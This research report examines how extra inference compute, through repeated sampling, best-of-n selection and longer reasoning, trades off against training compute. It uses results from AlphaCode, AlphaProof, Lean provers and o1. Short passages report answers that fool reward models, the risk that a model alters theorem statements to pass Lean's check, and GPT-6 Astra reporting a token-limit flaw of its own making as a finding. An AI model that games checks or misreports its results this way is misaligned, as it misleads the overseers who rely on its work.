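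Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt solves the problem. Under mild conditions, it does so only if the density has this form. With this density, the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b. Roughly, k attempts solve most problems with p above 1/k and few of those below it, so the share still unsolved is proportional to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, a developer needs about ten times as many attempts to halve the failures. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1).

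### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

The measurements behind this work come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The team sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using problems from GSM8K, MATH, the programming contest set CodeContests, and MiniF2F-MATH, a set of 130 school-level problems stated in Lean. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose steadily on all five sets. GSM8K and MATH have no automatic checker, so the team used the answer key, and those results assume a perfect judge that can pick out any correct answer.

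On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about 5 percentage points per doubling of attempts. At the time, the best system limited to one attempt solved 43%. That comparison favors sampling, because an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug often has to write such tests first.

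Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that these curves are nearly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80% solved. In that range, each further percentage point requires multiplying the compute by a similar factor, which is typical of brute force. Chess engines also have to multiply their search for each further gain in rating.

Repeated sampling helped weak models most, as long as they had some chance of success. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But eight models from the Pythia family solved none of them in 10,000 attempts, probably because their training included less code. When the chance of success per attempt is that close to zero, no practical number of attempts can replace the missing training.

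Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama models at equal test-time compute, which gives the smaller model about nine attempts for each one by the larger. The smaller model solved more problems on MiniF2F-MATH, GSM8K and MATH at every budget, so the exchange rate there was below 1, meaning that less training required no extra compute per problem. On CodeContests the larger model was almost always better. The two benchmarks with real checkers gave opposite results. The formula for a single problem suggests why, since nine attempts by the small model beat one by the large model only if the large model's chance per attempt is less than about nine times as high.

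At 2024 prices, sampling a weaker model several times solved more software issues for less money than sampling stronger models once. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% for $39 with GPT-4o.

Within a model family, the curves had similar slopes on the logarithmic axis but different horizontal positions. A smaller model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of a larger model's attempts to reach any given success rate. This resembles the constant exchange rate between training and search that Jones found in Hex.

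### The AlphaCode estimate

Epoch AI had already estimated a full tradeoff in 2023, using results from AlphaCode with unlimited attempts at each programming problem. In its formula, the success rate is an S-curve in the logarithm of test-time compute, and the slope of the middle section is

b = a log C + A

where C is training compute and a and A are constants fitted to the data. More training makes the curve steeper. In Epoch AI's formula for Hex, by contrast, more training doesn't change what search adds.

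| Success rate | Cut in training compute | Rise in test-time compute | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 32 to 100 |
| Close to 100% | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 32 |

These rates are worse than the rate of 15 in Hex, but search could replace four orders of magnitude of training here, compared with at most 1.6 in Epoch AI's Hex refit.

The long span is largely an extrapolation. Epoch AI extended the formula over twice the range of the data used to fit it, and had low confidence in the result. AlphaCode's success rate was still rising after a millionfold increase in test-time compute, but it may not keep rising indefinitely. The formula's changing slope also fits poorly with the parallel curves that Brown and colleagues later found. In the formula, the multiple of attempts that separates two models grows as the success rate rises, which doesn't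 happen if the slopes are the same.

The pass@k of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off as the number of attempts grew, which is a further reason to doubt the formula for unlimited attempts. If AlphaCode's pass@k eventually levels off too, the formula is wrong, and the tradeoff may look more like the one Epoch AI found when AlphaCode could submit only ten answers. With that limit, sampling could replace only about one order of magnitude of training.

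A plateau isn't inevitable in mathematics, though. Llama 3 8B produced a correct answer to 82.9% of MATH problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. Some apparent plateaus come from errors in the benchmark. The answer key was wrong for the only GSM8K problem on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama never matched it in 10,000 attempts.

### Searching for proofs

Lean provides an exact simulator as well as an exact check. DeepMind used both in AlphaProof, a version of AlphaZero for proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter network, which suggests next steps and estimates how many remain. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean. The main training phase, in which AlphaProof learned from its own attempts, took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on one TPU, Google's AI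 chip.

The team then tested the trained system at four budgets on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

| Average compute per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
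| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Between the first two rows, the search budget grows 360-fold and the success rate rises by 10 to 12 percentage points, or about 1.3 points per doubling. For the larger budgets, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained its network on them. This mixes training with test-time compute, so the last two rows don't measure what more search would have achieved. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems take as much compute as the whole main training phase.

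The extra compute helped some subjects far more than others. Hubert and colleagues report that a 360,000-fold increase, from the smallest budget to the largest, raised the success rate on IMO number theory problems from 38.6% to 75.7%, but on combinatorics only from 11.2% to 20.3%.

One of their measurements is close to Jones's method. They tested snapshots from different stages of training with different amounts of search, and found that later snapshots needed far less search to solve the same share of past IMO problems. The final version solved about 30% with 300 simulations, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more. So even with an exact simulator and an exact check, search could replace training only up to a point. However, the snapshots all came from one training run, while Jones compared networks of many sizes.

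A checker can also return errors that a model can use to revise its answer. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a model that writes a whole proof, then revises it using Lean's error messages. Without revision, it needed 8,192 attempts to prove one problem from the 2022 IMO. With 8 to 16 attempts and up to 8 to 16 revisions of each, it succeeded using the equivalent of 64 to 256 attempts, which is 32 to 128 times fewer. The pass@k formula doesn't apply to such a system, because each revision depends on earlier failures and p changes between revisions.

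Revision also worked on harder problems. Seed-Prover used this light method to solve 201 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems stated in Lean. A method that used more compute, and also worked separately on intermediate results the model had failed to prove, raised the total to 331.

### Better models or more attempts

PutnamBench scores rose sharply in the following year, but the number of attempts explains little of the rise. The January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes an early system, Self-play Theorem Prover, which solved 8 of 672 problems with 3,200 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28 with one attempt at each and ten uses of Lean or other tools. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.5 solved 670, also with one attempt at each.

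By then, an "attempt" meant something very different. The h1 harness is a program that lets a model edit a proof, see Lean's response and continue until the proof passes or the money runs out. Its longest successful attempts included one that took 95 hours and one with 1,123 rounds in which a model summarised its progress and started again. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of compute.

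Cost is a better guide. *Beyond the Library* (June 2026) put the cost per problem at $54 for Aleph Prover, a leading system that scored 94%, and at about $168 for a version of Seed-Prover that scored 86%. By October, h1 with GPT-5.5 had solved all 672 problems for about $18 each, including failed attempts and repeats on the last two problems. More sampling alone can't raise the score while lowering the cost.

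*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares two specialised 32-billion-parameter models on miniF2F, a larger set of school competition problems. The new model solved 93.0% with 2,048 attempts, while the older Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 92.2% with 8,192. With better training, the new model needed at most a quarter as many attempts to match the older one. The result doesn't give an exchange rate, because the models differ in both the method and the amount of training.

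Moalla and colleagues separate the effects most clearly because they kept the harness fixed and changed the model or the budget. The table shows results on 100 formally stated research problems that mathematicians had already solved.

| Model | Spending limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
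| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |

With at least 16 times the budget, DeepSeek's model solved 14 more problems, and with six times the budget, Gemini solved seven more. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.6 Sol cut the cost of solving 66 problems by almost two-thirds, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 with a larger budget. The table reports costs in money, not operations, and gives no figures for training compute, so it shows the value of a better model but not the exchange rate between training and search.

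The harness mattered as much as either. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while an earlier harness, AxProverBase, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each response from Lean, whereas h1 makes small changes and reuses earlier text cheaply. Anyone measuring an exchange rate has to hold the harness constant, or a difference in software will look like a difference in training or search.

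Spending the budget on one long attempt can also work better than making several attempts. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, single attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, while groups of three attempts needed $202 to match that rate. With larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

The same shift away from mass sampling appears in research mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's internal model produced 372 results in October 2026 from about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. Thousands of independent samples per problem therefore can't explain these results, although each agent still did a lot of thinking.

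### What an exact check leaves out

Tests and proof checkers can check only what someone has specified. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct, and errors like this make a system look worse than it is.

Tests that accept wrong code are a bigger problem for repeated sampling. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being correct and passing, and probability q of being wrong but passing anyway. The first attempt to pass is then correct with probability

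p / (p + q)

however many attempts the system makes. If p and q are both 0.1%, several thousand attempts will almost certainly produce a program that passes, but it will be wrong half the time. On a harder problem where p is 0.01% and q is unchanged, it will be wrong about 91% of the time. More sampling raises the measured success rate toward 100% in both cases, while the true rate stops at 50% or 9%. A fallible judge creates similar trouble when it picks the best of many answers.

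Lean doesn't accept wrong proofs in this way, but a model could change the statement or add an assumption. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) therefore counts a problem as solved only if the proof compiles, leaves the original statement unchanged and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

These checks can't show that the formal statement matches what its author meant. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on a public collection of formally stated conjectures, it produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved more than 20 years earlier. The formal version was missing a hypothesis, so the disproof was valid but concerned a different statement. A longer search is more likely to find such a loophole if one exists.

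Such mistakes do little harm during training. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from a million ordinary problems, and a bad translation still gave it something to prove or disprove. The mistakes matter when someone wants the answer to a particular question. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that some of the other results "could have issues". Mathematicians don't have to check every step of a Lean proof, but they still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

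## What does extra sampling buy when no exact check exists?

If a language model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, 50 samples have a 99.5% chance of including a correct answer. But a user who needs one answer still has to pick out a correct one, and a random pick is right only 10% of the time. An exact verifier can identify a correct sample, but none exists for an essay, a diagnosis or a research plan, so a system has to choose less reliably. It can take a vote, run a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers, or have a reward model or the language model score the samples.

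### Why more votes can lower accuracy

Majority voting needs no judge, but Wu and colleagues proved that its accuracy levels off. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) add in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that voting can hurt performance on hard tasks. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easier and half are harder, and each has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model answers correctly 70% of the time on the easier questions and 45% of the time on the harder ones.

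| Samples per question | Easier questions | Harder questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% | 64% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |

Accuracy rises quickly with more samples on the easier questions because the correct answer has a large lead. On the harder questions, the wrong answer leads only narrowly, so the vote takes hundreds of samples to settle on the wrong answer. Average accuracy therefore peaks at a moderate number of samples. If more training raised the model's accuracy on the harder questions from 45% to 55%, extra votes on those questions would raise the average instead of lowering it.

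Voting also requires that separate samples can reach the same answer, which happens with numerical calculations but almost never with essays. When a question has many possible answers, it takes many samples before any of them has a clear lead.

### The ceiling on a fallible checker

Tests that accept wrong programs put a ceiling on repeated sampling, and so does any other checker that makes such mistakes. Suppose a fraction p of the samples is correct, and the checker passes all of these plus a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

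p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this ceiling is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 69%, however many samples the system draws. The table shows how quickly the system approaches it.

| Samples allowed | At least one is correct | At least one passes | System returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 66% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.96% | 69% |
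| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

p/(1 − p) × 1/f

so a checker that passes one wrong answer in 20 multiplies the odds by 20, in this case from 1:9 to 20:9. For a weaker model that is right 1% of the time, the same checker raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a ceiling of 17%. If a better-trained model is right 20% of the time on its first attempt, the weaker one can't match it with any number of samples, and the exchange rate becomes infinite. To reach 69%, the weaker model would need a checker that passes only one wrong answer in 220.

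Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, a weaker model couldn't have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. One faulty program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

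The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. But the formula predicts part of the pattern even if f is the same for every model, because a lower p reduces the ceiling. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling.

A wrong answer can also do more damage than no answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an accepted wrong one loses c points, sampling is worthwhile only when accepted answers are correct more than c/(1 + c) of the time. With a penalty of 4, that threshold is 80%, so a system with the 69% ceiling would do better not to answer. Using this penalty on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. Programs for easy tasks passed within the first few attempts, and those that eventually passed on the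 harder remaining tasks were more likely to be wrong. With a smaller penalty, the best number was much higher for some models, including Code Llama.

### AlphaCode with ten submissions

People who have to check answers themselves can look at only a few. Epoch AI modelled this situation using AlphaCode's results when the system could generate any number of programs but submit only ten. About 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace one order of magnitude of training compute, an exchange rate of about 28. Performance plateaued beyond that point. Allowing unlimited submissions left the rate similar, between 32 and 100, but extended the estimated span of this trade-off to four orders of magnitude.

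A calculation shows how such a plateau can arise. Suppose a share r of the programs that pass the system's filter is correct, and the system can't tell these programs apart. Ten random picks then include a correct program with probability 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰, which is about 40% when r is 5%. More sampling makes the pool larger without changing r, so this probability stays the same. Training a better model can raise r, and in Epoch AI's formula the plateau rises with the logarithm of training compute.

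The fitted tradeoff looked the same for small and large models, but Epoch AI had low confidence in this because the data covered few orders of magnitude. For most language tasks, it expected that replacing about one order of magnitude of training compute would take one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. It expected that five to six orders of magnitude more inference could replace three to four of training only where checking an answer takes little compute and a system can make many attempts.

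### How the highest score can pick the wrong answer

In best-of-n, an answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Sampling more answers, like searching deeper in a game, turns up more overrated options, so the chosen answer can get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and 0.1% are wrong answers that fool the reward model into giving them the top score. The reward model ranks all other wrong answers below the correct ones. Best-of-n then succeeds if the samples include a correct answer and none of the deceptive ones, which has probability

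0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ

This is 20% with one sample and 97% with 25, but it falls to 90% with 100 samples, 37% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. The average score of the chosen answer rises throughout.

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of each answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human raters. This model labelled the data used to train other reward models, then scored the answers they chose. Larger language models gave better answers overall and gained less when a reward model chose among extra samples. They were still about as prone to over-optimisation as smaller ones, since the gap between predicted and actual reward was about as large.

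According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the true reward in those experiments first rose with the square root of K, a measure of how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, and then fell. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This gives 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, with square roots of 1.2 and 2.4. So even before over-optimisation sets in, a hundred times as many samples only about doubles the gain.

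### Choosing more cautiously

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tests a remedy that picks an answer at random instead of always returning the one with the highest score. An answer's probability of being picked rises with the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, so a developer can draw more samples without making it favour them more strongly. The table shows how the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, changed with 8,192 samples compared with a single answer.

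| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, cautious choice | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from thousands of samples gave worse answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems than a single attempt. Cautious choice removed this loss but made little difference when the reward model was good. Many of the differences between cautious and ordinary choice were within the margin of error, and the team gave the cautious method its best setting in each case, which favours it. Changing the reward model had a much larger effect, raising the gain on MATH from 3% to 42%.

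Huang and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every selection method. For any method, there are cases in which its reward falls short of the best available by at least

¼ √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error and C measures how rare good answers are among the samples. If the goal is to return one of the correct answers, which make up a share p of the samples, C is 1/p. With p = 1% and an average squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only 0.25% of samples are correct, it is at least 0.5. Training the language model to produce correct answers more often reduces this shortfall, and so does improving the reward model. Sampling more does neither.

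### When sampling beats more training data

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies the tradeoff in a model simple enough to solve with formulas. A "teacher" assigns each input a true value using a fixed linear formula. A student learns from n examples with noise of variance σ², then draws k predictions for each new input. A judge estimates the value with its own linear formula and scores each prediction by how close it is to that estimate.

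If the judge's formula is the same as the teacher's, the student has plenty of data and few assumptions to unlearn, and the system always takes the best of a large number of predictions, the average squared error is about

πσ² / (k² √(1 − 2x))

where x is proportional to σ²/n². Doubling the number of predictions cuts the error by 75%. Doubling the training data cuts x to a quarter, and if x starts at 0.01, the error falls by only 0.8%. Sampling therefore does far better than more data under these conditions.

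Sampling's advantage shrinks on harder tasks, which the model represents with more noise. If the noise variance is four times as high, x is 0.04 and doubling the data cuts the error by 3.1%. Sampling still helps far more, but training is about four times as useful as it was at the lower noise level. When the system chose less strictly among the predictions, Halder and Pehlevan found settings in which more data helped more than extra samples.

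The comparison favours sampling partly because the judge already has the teacher's formula, so selecting with it means picking the sample closest to a known answer. The calculation also leaves out the resources used to train the judge. It counts samples and training examples rather than operations, so it can't provide an exchange rate between training and search.

If the judge's formula is far enough from the teacher's, the error falls and then rises as k grows. The researchers found a similar pattern in real language models. When Mistral-7B judged answers from Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at a limited number of samples. But with a reward model trained to check each step of a mathematical solution, errors fell almost steadily as a power law. The researchers also describe a method that combines voting with a reward model. It discards answers that appear too rarely before scoring the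 rest, which removes rare answers that the reward model would score too highly.

### More data for the judge

Most of these experiments use maths or programming, where researchers can look up the correct answer afterwards. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n on a broader range of requests, taken from a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, instead of people, to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on the results. The smaller models then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests.

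The team's theory limits the average gain to

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is here the spread in the quality of answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further sampling can't raise the limit until the reward model has more data. If all the compared answers are relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by a little under 40%.

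The measured gains fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns to data diminish steeply but doesn't settle the exact form. A developer who wants to use more samples should therefore also collect more comparisons, which counts as training effort. The gains also depend on another model's judgments, which may miss problems that people would notice.

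### Office work and research

Few published studies appear to measure how repeated sampling affects writing, medical advice or long office tasks. The evidence is better on how well models do such work and how well they judge it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgment.

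In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Running the experiment a hundred times and letting GPT-6 Astra choose the best report might not help, because it could mistake the flaw for a discovery each time.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six met the standard for employees. The models preferred their own output to better human work and tended to rely on their first attempts. This weakens the case for letting a model decide when its work is finished, since it may stop before matching what a person would do.

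Earlier studies found the same preference. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models consistently preferred products and academic papers described by language models over those described by humans. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses studies in which models rated their own writing above that of other models, and the bias persisted after researchers accounted for real differences in quality.

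When a model chooses among its own samples, a general preference for its own style doesn't affect the choice, because every sample benefits equally. It is a bigger problem if the model makes the same mistakes when checking as when answering. If it accepts 80% of its wrong answers and all of its correct ones, checking multiplies the odds of being right by only 1.25. A model that is right 10% of the time would then reach about 12%, however many samples it drew.

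### Is judging easier than producing?

Sampling without an exact check relies on the assumption that a system can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Some measurements support this. Aouad and colleagues' smallest reward model had 0.6 billion parameters, yet it could pick out better answers from a language model with 4 billion. The 42% gain on MATH likewise came from using a reward model with only 3 billion parameters. Both reward models had been trained on many examples of good and bad answers, and the answers they chose were better than the typical sample.

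In other tests, judging work was harder than producing it. On GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini's typical answer was better than the one the OASST reward model chose from thousands. Epoch AI's staff could tell that an experiment run by GPT-6 Astra had failed, but the model couldn't. This is more likely in open-ended work, because recognising a good experiment or a clear chart takes much of the same skill as making one.

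Even a reliable judge can't help if none of the samples is good. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. An agent can judge such a method by running it and measuring the improvement, which is much easier than judging an essay. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

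## How much does each doubling of thinking tokens add, compared with chess search?

A model that reasons for longer still gives a single answer, so nobody has to choose among samples. Longer reasoning is also the closest counterpart to giving a chess engine more time for a move, which gained Stockfish about 73 Elo per doubling in 60-second games. A comparable figure for thinking tokens requires knowing how many tokens a model used and what it would have scored with fewer.

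### Setting and measuring the budget

The simplest control is an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Some models also accept a maximum number of thinking tokens. Another method, forced continuation, was used with s1, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2025. Each time s1 produced the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaced the marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. This raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The program could also insert the marker early to make the model stop and answer.

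The requested thinking budget only loosely determines how much a model thinks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found a modest correlation between requested budgets and the tokens models used, so they plotted accuracy against the actual length of the reasoning.

A hard cap is more precise, but the score can then reflect whether the model finished rather than how well it reasoned. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), the thinking and the final answer shared one token limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model finished 37% of its answers to maths questions and got 99% of those right. It got only 32% right when the limit cut it off, so its overall accuracy was 57%. With thinking switched off, it scored 93%.

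Cutting off only the thinking can give a very different result. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) applied s1-style budget forcing to another model and found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was flat from the smallest budget, 256 thinking tokens, upward.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a simple formula for accuracy under a cap of *g* tokens:

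accuracy = p_max × φ(g)

Here p_max is the accuracy with no token limit, and φ(g) rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve. φ(g) can be read as the chance that a solution fits within *g* tokens. If p_max is 80% and the median solution takes 4,000 tokens, a 4,000-token cap gives 40% accuracy.

Under this formula, a higher cap helps wordy models most. In the tests of *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4,844 tokens without a tight cap and Qwen-3.6-Plus averaged 18,099, with similar accuracy. Models with shorter reasoning generally lost less accuracy under a cap of a few thousand tokens. Part of the gain from doubling a cap therefore reflects the model's wordiness.

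Models also tend to think longer about harder problems, which can hide the benefit of thinking. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. A graph of accuracy against tokens would slope downward, even if the extra tokens had raised the model's score on the hard questions from 10% to 40%. Measuring the gain requires comparing different budgets on the same questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking one model's completed runs and working out which would have succeeded under a lower limit. This keeps the problems constant, although a model that knew about the lower limit might have worked differently.

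### From 20% to 80% with a hundred times the compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 with a graph of its accuracy on the AIME against test-time compute. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. A second graph showed accuracy against training compute. Neither compute axis had numbers, but Toby Ord worked out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, more test-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%.

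Ord found almost the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on a mock version of the AIME. Several families of OpenAI models also had roughly this slope on ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles on which ARC Prize tested o3. He says the pattern is common, especially on tests that need a lot of reasoning. Other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, usually a worse one.

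Claude's gains from longer reasoning vary by subject. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* reports gains of 45 percentage points on the mock AIME and 28 on the hardest MATH problems, where the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the base model's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was 15 points with more than ten times the tokens.

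Those data came from Epoch AI. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on other tests and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. They had also received extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking, but it suggests that the slope isn't as steep on every task as it is on the AIME.

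### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Ord argued in his January 2025 essay for Forethought that people were misreading these graphs. A straight line represents exponential growth when the vertical axis is logarithmic, as in most graphs of computer chip progress, but when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, it means that steady gains require exponentially growing resources.

When accuracy rises from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute, each gain of 10 percentage points multiplies the compute needed by about 2.2. If 20% accuracy takes one unit of compute, 50% takes 10, 70% takes 46 and 80% takes 100. Going from 70% to 80% therefore adds 54 units, more than the total needed to reach 70%. Longer run times were already visible in 2024, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported that o1 needed 70 hours for 400 puzzles that GPT-4o got through in 30 minutes.

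Brute-force sampling produces similar lines, so a straight line can't show that a model is searching intelligently. Ord suggested looking for a steeper line or a higher plateau instead. Shifting a line to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor, but the compute needed still grows at the same rate along the line. He compared a steeper line to alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess engine skip moves that can't affect its choice. Pruning can halve the exponent in the amount of compute a search needs, which doubles the slope.

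In reply to Ord's broader argument, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, so a user who waits may pay much less for the same score. The curve for any one model keeps the same shape, however, and someone who wants the highest possible score today still has to multiply the compute for each improvement.

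The mixture of problems in the benchmark can also shape the curve, as it can with repeated sampling. Suppose each problem becomes solvable at a certain number of tokens, and these numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 100,000. Accuracy on the whole benchmark then rises in a straight line on Ord's graph, although accuracy on each problem rises in a single jump.

### Accuracy on the Elo scale

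Accuracy can be converted to Elo by treating the benchmark as an opponent that the model beats whenever it answers correctly. A model with accuracy *p* then has a lead of

400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

points. At 20% the model is 241 points behind the benchmark, and at 80% it is 241 ahead, a gain of 482. A hundredfold increase is 6.64 doublings, so each doubling adds about 72 points. In other words, the odds of a correct answer grow by 52% with each doubling, or in proportion to compute to the power 0.6.

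The table applies the same conversion to other results. The voting and scoring rows start from o1's accuracy with one long chain of reasoning.

| Use of extra compute | Accuracy | Increase in compute | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME, longer thinking | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 72 |
| o1 on AIME, vote among 64 answers | 74.4% to 83.3% | 64 times | 16 |
| o1 on AIME, highest-scored of 1,000 answers | 74.4% to 92.7% | 1,000 times | 26 |
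| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, more samples | 75.7% to 87.5% | 172 times | 19 |
| 9-billion-parameter model on maths, cap raised from 1,024 tokens | 41.8% to 66.8% | 2 times | 179 |

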